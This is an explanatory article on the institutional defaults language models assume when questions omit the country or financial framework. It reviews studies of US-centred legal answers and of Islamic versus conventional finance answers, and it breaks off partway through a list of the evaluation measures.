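# Dominant Institutions as Default Assumptions in Language Models

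## What an institutional default is

Language models answer many practical questions about money, law and family. The correct answer often depends on which rules govern the person asking, such as their country's tax law, their system of inheritance, or whether they use interest-bearing loans or contracts that avoid interest. If the question doesn't specify the rules, the model has to assume some. The rules it assumes are its institutional default.

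*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) introduces an experiment on Islamic and conventional finance with a borrower who asks what happens if a loan payment is late. The paper gives two correct answers. Under the standards of AAOIFI, a Bahrain-based body that writes widely used rules for Islamic financial contracts, the borrower pays a penalty to charity and nothing compounds. Under Regulation Z, a US consumer credit rule, the borrower pays late fees, and interest accrues at the contract's rate.

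Both answers are simplified. The AAOIFI standard on late payers, reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Procrastinating Debtor*, forbids any compensation for delay, whether for lost income or for a fall in the currency's value. The borrower owes the donation to charity only if they promised it in the contract. The standard covers debtors who can pay but do not, and excludes those who are insolvent. It also lets the lender recover legal costs, and a contract may make all remaining instalments payable once the borrower misses one.

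Regulation Z, for its part, does not set late fees. The relevant section, which appears online as eCFR's *Content of disclosures*, only obliges the lender to disclose them. Their size generally depends on the lender, the contract and state law, according to CFPB's *When are late fees charged on a car loan?*, a page from the US consumer finance regulator. On the typical car loan, interest also accrues daily on the outstanding balance, as the regulator explains in CFPB's *Worried about making your auto loan payments?*

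### The terms

An *institutional framework* is a set of rules that settles a practical question, such as a country's tax law, Islamic finance or a system of inheritance. Frameworks can contain smaller ones, so a model that applies Islamic finance to a question from a customer in Kuala Lumpur still has to select which version of its rules to use. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Guidelines on Late Payment Charges for Islamic Banking Institutions* (2013), which took effect in 2012, let Islamic banks recover their actual loss from a late payer, which is more than the AAOIFI text allows. A contract clause in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, SAMA's *Payment of Late Payment Amount* (2021), lets the creditor keep enough to cover actual costs, but not missed opportunities, and sends the rest to charity. The State Bank of Pakistan has adopted a group of AAOIFI standards, including the one on late payers,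 and has issued its own amendments and clarifications to the group.

A question is *underspecified* when its correct answer depends on a framework it does not name. "Which grades are primary school?", an example from *MAPLE* (2026), has a different answer in each country. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any question whose meaning is unclear without more context, including questions with an unclear reference (which team is "the Giants"?) or an unclear standard (the "best" smartwatch). Its classifier marked between 16% and 53% of the questions in four widely used test sets as underspecified. Those shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with expert labels only about three times in four, but the problem clearly extends beyond law and money.

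The same request may be complete in one context and underspecified in another. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes this point about instructions to software agents. For example, a user who asks "What happens if I pay late?" doesn't need to name a country if they have just pasted in the contract.

A *default* is the framework a model applies when the question does not specify one. The term describes the model's behaviour, whether or not a developer intended it.

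### Three ways an answer can fail

An answer can rely on a framework that does not apply to the user. It can misstate the rules of the framework that does apply. Or it can hide which framework it assumed. These are separate failures, and each can occur alone. Suppose the borrower's contract follows the AAOIFI standards:

| Answer | Does the framework apply? | Are its rules accurate? | Does the answer name it? |
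|---|---|---|---|
| "On a typical US car loan, interest keeps accruing daily and the contract may add a late fee." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Under the AAOIFI standards, the bank may charge you for the income it lost." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Your debt does not grow, but you owe a donation if you promised one in the contract." | Yes | Yes | No |

The last answer doesn't harm this borrower. But if someone with an American car loan got the same sentence, they couldn't tell from it that it described a different kind of contract.

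Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, call the danger of relying on the wrong country's rules "institutional-framework misselection risk". A model can make this mistake even when it knows the right rules. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, give the example of a model that knows the drinking age in Indonesia but answers with the American one when someone asks in Indonesian. A test that names the country would miss this error because the model no longer has to work out which country's rules apply.

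The reverse mistake is to test only which framework the model picked. One of the wrong answers that Elbadry and colleagues offered to models uses Islamic terms but requires a 30% deposit and makes the customer liable for damage before taking possession. Neither rule is in the standard the answer cites. A test that looked only for Islamic vocabulary would count this answer as a success. A customer would also have trouble spotting the error, because the wrong answers cite the same standard numbers and use the same professional tone as the right ones.

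### Common law and civil law

Common law is the legal tradition of England and most of its former colonies, in which court precedents are a main source of law. Civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, Latin America and much of East Asia, is based on written codes. Engel (2024), in *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?*, calls what a court does when someone breaks a contract a classic example of the contrast.

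Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver a hundred office chairs for 10,000 and then refuses, and the buyer can't find the same chairs elsewhere for less than 12,000. The buyer asks, "Can I make them deliver?" In a common-law country such as England, the answer is usually no. The buyer gets damages instead, enough to put them in the position they would have been in if the supplier had delivered, which here is 2,000. In a civil-law country such as Germany, the answer is usually yes, because the court can order the supplier to deliver and a bailiff can enforce the order.

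English courts normally award damages for a breach of contract rather than order performance, even when the breach is deliberate. In 1995 the company Argyll decided to close its Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre, although its lease obliged it to keep the store open. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to perform the lease, but the House of Lords reversed that order in *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores*, according to The Independent's *Law Report*. The judges treated performance as an exceptional remedy, whereas a successful claimant gets damages as of right.

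The doctrine may not greatly change what people actually receive. In 1970, Israel replaced the common-law rule with one that makes enforced performance the primary remedy. In *A New Empirical Study of Contract Remedies*, Anidjar, Katz and Zamir (2019) compared judgments from before and after the switch. Claimants asked for enforcement in 44% of cases under the new law, down from 61%. The Supreme Court ordered it in 37% of the cases in which it granted some remedy, down from 56%. The researchers attribute the decline to longer lawsuits, which grew from about three years to about seven and made an order to perform less attractive. Because so much else changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the switch, but it provides no evidence that the switch increased enforcement.

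The textbook answer to "What is the usual remedy?" depends on the legal tradition, but the answer to "What will I probably get?" may not, which matters to anyone marking a model's answers.

### A murabaha sale and a loan

Islamic finance follows Islamic law, which prohibits *riba*, generally understood to include interest, so it uses sale, lease and profit-sharing contracts instead. One of these is the *murabaha*, a sale at cost plus an agreed profit. For example, a customer who wants a car asks the bank to buy it. The bank pays the dealer 20,000, becomes the owner, and resells the car to the customer for 23,000, paid in 36 monthly instalments of about 639.

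A conventional bank could instead lend the customer 20,000 at about 9.3% a year, and a customer who paid on time would pay the same amounts on the same dates under either contract. Sceptics have therefore long objected that the mark-up is interest under another name. Jacobin's *Holy Profits*, whose subtitle calls Islamic banking a "mirage", is similarly sceptical. American disclosure law partly supports this view. For a sale on credit, the section of Regulation Z in eCFR treats what the buyer pays for the credit as a "finance charge" and adds it to the cash price. By that definition, the car costs 20,000 and the finance charge is 3,000, the same as on the loan.

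Defenders reply that the bank sold something it owned and bore the risk of damage until handover, while a lender only charges for the use of money. The Quran permits trade and forbids *riba*. Defenders add that the price cannot increase once agreed. An appendix to the AAOIFI standard, also reproduced by IslamicMarkets, classes any increase in a debt as *riba* and describes pre-Islamic lenders who let debtors choose between settling now and paying more for extra time.

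The objection is right about the arithmetic of a contract that runs smoothly. How much the bank's ownership adds depends on how long it lasts and what could go wrong during that time. The two contracts differ when a customer pays late. If a customer stops paying for a year with 10,000 of the loan's principal outstanding, interest adds about 930 to the debt, before any late fees. Under the AAOIFI standard, a murabaha customer who could pay but doesn't still owes the bank whatever remained of the 23,000, plus the costs of recovering it, and owes charity any donation promised in the contract. A model can describe this difference correctly without taking a side in the argument over *riba*, as long as it is clear which contract the customer signed.

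### How this differs from bias in opinions

Much research on bias in language models concerns values and opinions, such as whether a model's views on religion or government are closer to those of Americans than to those of Nigerians. Such a study may have no correct answer to measure against. Wang and Suresh instead recorded which jurisdiction a model assumes, meaning the country, state or region whose law applies. Once the jurisdiction is known, a statement about late fees there is either right or wrong.

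Law and fact sometimes determine which framework applies, as with which country taxes a person's salary, but in other cases the person may be able to choose. In Saudi Arabia, conventional and Islamic banks both hold licences, so a customer may be free to choose between them, and Elbadry and colleagues warn that a name or a declared religion does not reveal the choice. A model that steers every customer called Muhammad towards a murabaha relies on a guess about their preferences. This is closer to stereotyping than to a mistake about the law, even if its description of the murabaha is correct.

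### When a default is harmless

Some default is unavoidable, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, argue that natural language is built to save effort by leaving the listener to fill the gaps. A model could not fill every gap by asking. The answer about late payment depends on the country, perhaps the state, the type of contract, its clauses, its date and whether the borrower is solvent. Even a model that asks "Which country are you in?" assumes that the country is what matters, when for a customer in Riyadh the type of contract may matter more.

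Wagner and colleagues separate omissions where the speaker has a preference, perhaps an unconscious one, from omissions where the speaker does not mind. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" will accept many results, so a default does no harm. Legal and financial questions rarely leave that much room. A borrower has a particular contract, whether or not they mention it, and an answer about another kind of contract doesn't answer their question.

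A default also does no harm where the frameworks agree. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked questions about laws, dates and measurements in twelve languages, and outside English the locally correct answer matched the American one about 26% of the time on average. Elbadry and colleagues dropped 78 of their 430 candidate questions because the Islamic and conventional answers differed in wording but led to the same economic outcome. Both teams looked for questions on which the answers would differ, so neither figure measures how often a default is harmless for real users.

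An institutional default is harmless to the users it fits. If most of a model's users live under the framework the model assumes, most of them will never notice the assumption, and the errors will affect the rest.

### The forms a response can take

Faced with an underspecified question, a model has five main options. For the borrower who may pay late, they look like this:

- **One framework, unannounced.** "You will owe a late fee, and interest will keep accruing."
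- **One framework, announced.** The same answer, opening with "Assuming you have a conventional loan in the United States".
- **Several frameworks compared.** The answer sets American practice beside the AAOIFI standard and leaves the borrower to find the right one.
- **General principles.** "The consequences depend on your contract, so contact the lender early." This is sound almost anywhere and settles very little.
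- **A question back to the user.** "Which country are you in, and is this an Islamic or a conventional contract?"

Studies do not always keep these apart. Wang and Suresh sorted responses into those that invoke a single jurisdiction, those that name several, those that stay generic, and refusals or off-topic replies. An answer that states its country and one that only mentions the IRS, the American tax agency, both count as single-jurisdiction, so the totals show which framework a model used but not whether its answer made that explicit. Clarifying questions also have no separate category, although Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for a missing location or state the scope of the answer. They concede that frequent questions also burden users, particularly newcomers who do not yet know the institutional vocabulary needed to reply.

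## Questions that leave out the country

Researchers can find out which country's rules a model assumes by asking about something that varies by country without naming one. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 such prompts on rights, tax, labour and public services. They listed topics, checked the list's coverage against legal datasets and international texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and removed country names, statutes, agencies and local terminology. The resulting prompts were short noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Patient rights and informed consent rules". A bilingual researcher wrote every prompt in both English and Chinese.

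Four of the seven models came from American developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). All of these developers have since released newer models. Each prompt ran under three conditions with different system prompts, which are standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. One condition had no system prompt. Another told the model to be a helpful assistant and to answer directly and concisely. The strictest told it: "Answer the question directly. Give only one answer: state your single best response." Seven models, 60 prompts, two languages and three conditions make 2,520 answers.

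One annotator, fluent in both languages, labelled all 2,520 answers by hand without knowing which model had written each one. Wang and Suresh avoided using a model as the judge because its own default might affect the labels. A second coder relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125 (83%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, though it is based on 6% of the answers.

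### What the models assumed

When told to give a single answer, the seven models used a US framework for 74.5% of the English prompts and a Chinese one for 53.3% of the Chinese prompts. With no system prompt, the US-developed models used a US framework for only 29.2% of English prompts, and the Chinese-developed models for only 16.1%. Most of their other answers compared several countries or kept to general principles.

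The table gives the percentage of answers that Wang and Suresh placed in each category:

| Models | System prompt | Language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-developed | None | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| US-developed | None | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| Chinese-developed | None | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
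| Chinese-developed | None | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| US-developed | Single answer | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| US-developed | Single answer | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Chinese-developed | Single answer | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Chinese-developed | Single answer | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

The 74.5% figure shows which country the models default to when they may not compare several, but not how often they would default to it without that restriction. The two conditions without the single-answer rule are a better guide to that. Under the "helpful assistant" instruction, the US-developed models used a US framework for 30.0% of English prompts. The share was similar when they were asked for a concise answer, but much higher when they were forbidden to give more than one.

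The single-answer rule had different effects in the two languages. In English, it raised the share of answers about one country from about 30% to 92% in the US-developed models and from 26% to 91% in the Chinese-developed ones. In Chinese, that share rose from 44% to 60% in the US-developed models but fell from 63% to 53% in the Chinese-developed ones, whose share of general answers rose from 18% to 47%. Wang and Suresh conclude that pressure to commit pushes a model towards one country. This fits the English answers well but the Chinese ones only in part. This may be because a short definition also satisfies the rule.

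### The two language gaps

To measure how much the language mattered, Wang and Suresh defined two gaps:

- China gap = share of Chinese prompts answered with a Chinese framework − share of English prompts answered with a Chinese framework
- US gap = share of English prompts answered with a US framework − share of Chinese prompts answered with a US framework

If language made no difference, both gaps would be zero. For the US-developed models with no system prompt, the China gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points.

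Answers from the same model tend to resemble each other, as do answers to the same prompt, so 2,520 answers carry less information than 2,520 independent ones would. Wang and Suresh accounted for this with a bootstrap, redrawing the models and prompts at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both gaps each time. The brackets show the range of the middle 95% of the results.

| Models | System prompt | China gap | US gap |
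|---|---|---|---|
| US-developed | None | 42.5 [17.1, 65.0] | 28.3 [17.1, 40.4] |
| US-developed | Helpful assistant | 44.6 [15.0, 70.8] | 28.7 [10.8, 47.5] |
| US-developed | Single answer | 57.9 [20.4, 84.6] | 69.6 [55.8, 81.7] |
| Chinese-developed | None | 53.9 [42.2, 66.1] | 15.0 [5.6, 24.4] |
| Chinese-developed | Helpful assistant | 44.4 [27.2, 60.6] | 17.2 [8.3, 27.2] |
| Chinese-developed | Single answer | 45.6 [18.9, 75.0] | 75.6 [66.7, 84.4] |

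All twelve intervals lie above zero, and both gaps were positive in all seven models under every condition, so the direction of the gaps is secure for models like these. Their size is much less certain because each group contains only three or four models.

The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's country. Across the three conditions, no US-developed model used a US framework for more than about 2% of Chinese prompts, and the Chinese-developed models used a Chinese framework for about 3% of English ones. Individual models still varied a good deal. GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%. Qwen3-8B used a Chinese framework for 38% of Chinese prompts and Qwen3.5-9B for 68%.

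### Could the wording explain the gaps?

The prompts may contain more clues about the country than Wang and Suresh intended. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. One prompt asks about *xingzheng fuyi*, a term in the title of mainland China's Administrative Reconsideration Law. Taiwan's equivalent statute has a different name. A human lawyer would probably also answer that prompt for the mainland. Two of the English prompts contain a smaller clue, the American spelling of "labor".

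Wang and Suresh accept that translated wording or a provider's hidden instructions could contribute to the gaps. They therefore claim only that language and framework are associated, not that language alone causes the association. The distinction may matter little to users, because someone who writes in Chinese will normally use Chinese legal vocabulary too.

Assuming that a question in simplified Chinese is about China is arguably sensible, since most people who write it live in mainland China. But the guess fails for a Chinese-speaking worker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance, which is the case that worries Wang and Suresh. Their audit can't measure how common such failures are, because its prompts didn't come from real users whose countries could be compared with the answers.

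The audit's use of noun phrases is a further limit. "The structure of the personal income tax system" reads like an encyclopedia title, and a survey of several countries is a natural response to it. Someone with a tax problem would more likely write "Do I have to declare this?", which invites a direct answer, and the model may then assume a country without saying so. But real requests also contain clues to the country, such as a currency or the name of a form. The audit could therefore overstate or understate what happens in ordinary use.

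### The US answer in eleven other languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested many more languages, with simpler questions. Their test set, LocQA, has 44 questions with short factual answers, such as "When does the fiscal year start?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" Translators put them into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 locales. A locale is a country or region paired with a language spoken there, such as Spanish in Mexico. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The set has 2,156 question-answer pairs (44 questions for 49 locales) but only 528 different prompts (44 questions in 12 languages).

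The translators had instructions to keep the questions ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they had to use the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have revealed the country. This requirement is stricter than the procedure behind the Chinese prompts in Wang and Suresh's audit.

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, and published the results in April 2026. Each model received only the question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then recorded which of the correct local answers each response gave and whether it gave the US answer. People checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with 92%. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge instead gave almost the same US-bias scores, with a correlation of 0.99.

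The US-bias score for a language is the share of questions on which the response offers the US answer, minus the share of local answers that are identical to the US one. Without this subtraction, a model that correctly said "21" for a country where the drinking age is 21 would look biased towards the US.

Suppose a language is spoken in four countries and a model is asked four questions. On every question, one country has the same answer as the US and the other three share a different one, so the expected frequency of the US answer is 1/4, or 0.25. If the model gives the US answer on two of the four questions, the observed frequency is 0.50 and the score is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

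The real average is almost the same. Over the 11 languages other than English, the models offered the US answer 50% of the time, against an expected 26%, for a score of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

### What the score counts as bias

A response can offer several answers, and the score counts the US answer whenever it is among them. In the made-up language this has an odd result:

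| What the model does on every question | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the answer that three of the countries share | 0 | −0.25 |
| Gives the answer of one country drawn at random | 0.25 on average | 0 |
| Lists the answers of all four countries, each with its country | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gives only the US answer | 1 | 0.75 |

A complete and fair comparison of countries scores as badly as a response that covers only the US. The judge's instructions reduce this problem a little by excluding a US answer that appears purely for contrast, as in "unlike in the US", but a US answer listed as one valid option still counts.

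The judge also checks only for the US answer and the answers of countries where the question's language is spoken. One Korean response gave the dialling codes for Korea, the US and Japan, but the judge would record only Korea and the US. So the score cannot distinguish a model that uses only the US as a comparison from one that lists a dozen countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues computed the score only for the US. An equivalent score for Britain or Japan would help to tell the two apart.

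Their breakdown of the responses is more informative than the score. It separates four kinds of US-centred response:

| Type | Share of responses | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 17.5% | The response gives the right local answer and adds the US one | A question in Korean about "my" dialling code gets Korea's code and the American one |
| Selection | 8.7% | The response prefers an answer that is right in the US and in only some countries with that language | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
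| Erasure | 6.5% | The US answer replaces the local ones | A question in French about "the constitution" gets the American constitution of 1787 |
| Framing | 1.4% | The response explains the local answer by comparison with the US | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets a comparison with English |

Together these make up 34% of responses. The remaining US answers, about 16%, are coincidences in which the local answer is the same.

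Only erasure gives every speaker of the language the wrong country's answer, and it happened in about one response in fifteen. Selection is correct for some users but could be dangerous for others, as with the emergency number. Intrusion makes up half of the total and is the mildest of the three, at least where the response makes clear which answer belongs to which country. The average score of 0.24 therefore mostly reflects models mentioning the US when nobody asked about it, and does not mean that a quarter of answers are wrong. Mor-Lan and colleagues link this tendency to instruction tuning, which made models offer more answers per question.

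In 18.2% of responses, the judge found neither a correct local answer nor the US one. Some of these responses were refusals or off-topic, and others hedged without naming a value. The share ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and models that gave fewer concrete answers had lower US-bias scores (a correlation of 0.80). A low score can therefore mean that a model rarely gives concrete answers, which may be wise or just unhelpful. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the empty responses, the models ranked similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81).

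### The law questions

LocQA's results look reassuring for people with legal questions. The US-bias score was 0.05 for law and 0.07 for leisure and culture, compared with 0.20 for holidays and calendars, 0.23 for language, and 0.30 for questions about the state and country.

The law category, however, has only three questions: whether jaywalking can lead to a fine, how many days of paid holiday workers are entitled to, and whether carrying pepper spray is illegal. On these, 54% of the local answers match the American one, so even a model that always gave the US answer would score no more than 0.46. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and the minimum age for a driving licence are also about law, but LocQA puts them under state and country, the category with the highest score. The low figure for "law" therefore reflects these three questions more than legal information in general.

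### Countries that share a language

A model that avoids the US answer must still choose among the countries where people speak the language. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this with a regional-bias score. For each locale, they divided the share of the model's matching answers that were valid there by the share expected from the list of correct answers. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. If a country is expected to account for 5% of the matches but accounts for 6%, its score is 1.2.

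In Spanish, answers for the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina came up more often than expected, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In French, France was overrepresented, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were underrepresented. In English, the US was overrepresented, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were underrepresented.

Locales with more speakers tended to score higher (r = 0.64), with scores rising by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers. The number of speakers accounts for about 41% of the variation between locales. Wealth and the amount of text online might explain some of the rest, but the study did not test either.

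Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the smaller countries as "erased". Whether the pattern is unfair depends on whether fairness means treating countries equally or treating speakers equally. Their score counts El Salvador as much as Mexico. A model designed to be right for as many Spanish speakers as possible would favour Mexico far more strongly than these models do. Neither policy helps a Salvadoran who is given Mexico's answer without being told which country it applies to.

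### When the question names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues then asked the same questions with the locale stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" If the US answer appeared only because the question was vague, it should now disappear. They calculated what share of the remaining mistakes were US answers and found that it was higher in more accurate models. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70% of the questions right. The researchers conclude that the tendency to give US answers persists as models improve.

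The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the measure is US answers as a share of errors, not of all answers. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 3 of its 30 mistakes are US answers. Another gets 95 right, and 1 of its 5 mistakes is a US answer. The better model has the higher share, 20% against 10%, even though it gave only one US answer and the other gave three. The judge in this test was also told to record any mention of the US answer, even one made for comparison. The correlations are compatible with the natural expectation that naming the country removes most of the problem, but they don't show how much remains.

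*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) compares questions that name the country with questions that only hint at it through their language, and calls the difference in performance the explicit–implicit localization gap. Part of such a gap may come from models that decline to guess. When no country was named, GPT-4o gave no answer to 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, whereas the Gemma models answered nearly all of them. Declining to guess may be good behaviour when the question really is incomplete, but a test of accuracy counts it as failure.

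### Requests that people actually sent

Both of these tests used questions that researchers had written. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) started instead from 3,077 English queries that people had sent to chatbots between 2023 and 2025. The researchers gave these to current models and checked the responses for several faults, including defaulting to the US without saying so.

Their rule for this fault is narrower than LocQA's. A response fails if the query contains no sign of a country and the response treats American agencies, laws, dollar amounts or professional standards as if they applied everywhere. It passes if it says clearly that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. This comes closer to the problem of a hidden default than a count of every answer that relies on American rules. These are the failure rates, in per cent, for factual queries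 and for analytical ones, meaning those that ask for advice, comparison or judgment:

| Model | Factual, no web search | Analytical, no web search | Factual, with web search | Analytical, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

Web search lowered failure rates only for Gemini. The rates rose for the other two models, roughly doubling for Claude. Ceron and colleagues ran statistical tests only for reductions, so the increases may be noise.

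These rates are much lower than Wang and Suresh's 29.2%, but they have a different denominator. Many of the queries have the same answer everywhere, such as a request for foods high in protein, and a query that mentions the US can't count as a failure. Only 247 of the 3,077 queries concern legal matters, and 888 concern money or work. The failure rate is presumably higher among queries whose answer depends on the country, though Ceron and colleagues do not report it. However, many of the people who wrote to these chatbots in English were probably Americans, for whom an American answer was right.

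The label is also unreliable. Two annotators who applied it separately reached a kappa of only 0.28, which rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. The model that graded the responses matched the human label 83% of the time, but on only 31 test cases. Two of the published examples suggest why people disagreed. In a clear case, someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the response listed the American tax agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal jobs site. In a less clear one, someone asked for the easiest way to make a lot of money, and the response suggested Craigslist and DoorDash. Those are American companies, but the advice to sell unused things and deliver food would work in many countries.

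*LUCid (2026)*, a test of personalization, provides a smaller piece of evidence for the same pattern. When the model knew nothing about the user, most answers to location-sensitive questions assumed a US or Western setting.

### Where the request comes from

When a question doesn't name a country, the software can supply one. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini, both with web search, 300 English questions that named no place. A third asked for something nearby, such as a plumber. Another third had answers that depend on location, such as the sales tax on a car, and the rest had answers that don't. The researchers separately varied the location that an application declares to the model and the country from which the request reaches the company's servers.

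ChatGPT used the declared location, down to the city, and ignored the network. With no declared location, it replied to 63% of the "nearby" questions by asking for a city or a ZIP code. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location, though "ZIP code" is an American term. When ChatGPT did not ask, it answered as if the user were in the US. The websites it cited overlapped more with those it cited for users in American cities (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with those for users in London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin (0.10).

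Gemini did the reverse, ignoring the declared location and answering for the country of the network. Asked which shop has the cheapest groceries, it recommended Aldi, Lidl and Tesco when the request came from Britain, and Aldi, Coles and Woolworths when it came from Australia. Moving the request from New York to Los Angeles made no difference.

This matters for every test that reaches a model through a company's programming interface. A team that sends its questions to Gemini from an American server could mistake the effect of the server's location for a US default in the model. This concern applies most directly to the web-search results of Ceron and colleagues, who used a model from the same Gemini family. Chen and Koudas did not test Gemini with search turned off, so it is unclear whether the server's location also affects the answers that Wang and Suresh or Mor-Lan and colleagues collected.

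Leaving out the country also limits what the tests show about ordinary users. An app that passes its user's city to the model supplies the detail that the researchers removed. Someone in Dublin who asks about sales tax might therefore get an Irish answer from a model that gives American answers in an audit. Chen and Koudas tested small models through programming interfaces in October 2026, and they caution that the consumer apps may behave differently.

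### Whom the unprompted answer suits

A researcher can also keep the vague question and change what the grader knows. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this with models that are now old. The researchers collected 1,881 queries that three language models had judged to need more context, and generated plausible follow-up questions and answers about details such as the asker's budget or expertise. Graders compared pairs of responses, sometimes seeing this context and sometimes not.

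Graders who had the context agreed with each other more often, by about 3 to 10 percentage points. The context could also change which model they preferred. Without it, model graders preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When they learned who was asking, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although both models had written their responses without the context. Human graders' preferences barely changed in that comparison, and switched only once the models had received the context too.

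This suggests that graders can overlook a model's assumption about the country when a question is about institutions. A grader who does not know where the user lives also has to assume a country, and may approve of an American answer because it fits the grader's own country. Most of the people Malaviya and colleagues recruited lived in the US or Britain.

The researchers also used the method to test which users a model's unprompted answers fit best. GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 queries for each of a dozen characteristics, including culture, income and age. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for its relevance to different kinds of user. The answers suited people from Western cultures better than people from other cultures, people on middle or high incomes better than those on low ones, and young and middle-aged adults better than children or the elderly.

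These ratings came from a model that may share the default under study, so checking them against human ratings is important. That check was small, with people rating 25 queries for each of three characteristics. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic situation, so the finding about economic situation is the least secure.

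## Choosing between Islamic and conventional finance

A model that knows a borrower lives in Riyadh still has to choose between Islamic and conventional finance. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (September 2026), Elbadry and colleagues tested how twelve models make this choice. Unlike Wang and Suresh's audit, their test also recorded whether the answer got the rules right.

### Four options for every question

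The test began with 811 Arabic questions about the AAOIFI standards, taken from *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of financial knowledge. Two specialists in Islamic finance removed 340 that no customer would ask, such as what qualifications a member of a Shariah board needs. They set aside another 41 that have no conventional counterpart. That left 430 on which Islamic and conventional finance might differ.

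Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question as a customer's situation and translated it into English. It removed contract names, standard numbers and religious terms, because a word like *murabaha* would reveal the framework. The model then wrote a conventional answer from the text of rules such as Regulation Z, and three finance specialists checked it against that text. Removing the 78 questions on which both frameworks led to the same outcome, and 48 more with inaccurate conventional answers, left 304.

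Sonnet also wrote a wrong answer for each framework. Each wrong answer contains two or three substantive errors, such as making the wrong party bear a loss. Specialists rejected about a fifth of the first drafts, which Sonnet then rewrote. Agreement between the specialists was good, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.85 across the checks.

Each question therefore has four options. For the borrower who pays late, they might look like this:

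| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Islamic** | "You owe a donation to charity if you promised one in the contract." | "The bank may charge you for the income it lost." |
| **Conventional** | "Interest keeps accruing, and the contract may add a late fee." | "Regulation Z fixes the late fee at 5% of the missed payment." |

Two smaller sets of questions serve as controls. The first has 64 questions with a conventional answer but no distinct Islamic one, and tests general knowledge of finance. The second has 41 questions that can be answered only under Islamic law, such as how to calculate *zakat*, the obligatory alms.

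Elbadry and colleagues then placed a short cue before each question, such as "I am a Muslim." They prepared 50 versions, including one with no cue and one with a neutral placeholder of similar length. They left out nonsensical combinations, such as a hedge-fund employee asking about a personal credit card, so each question appeared with an average of about 39 of the 50.

Three of the twelve models were frontier models, the most capable group at the time: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced them at the frontier. The other nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three of those (ALLaM-7B, Fanar-9B and SILMA-9B) came from projects that focus on Arabic. Every model answered in both English and Arabic.

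### Separating the framework from the rule

Three measures summarize the answers:

- **Islamic activation** = Islamic answers, correct or incorrect ÷ all answers
- **Knowledge Rate** = correct answers in either framework ÷ all answers
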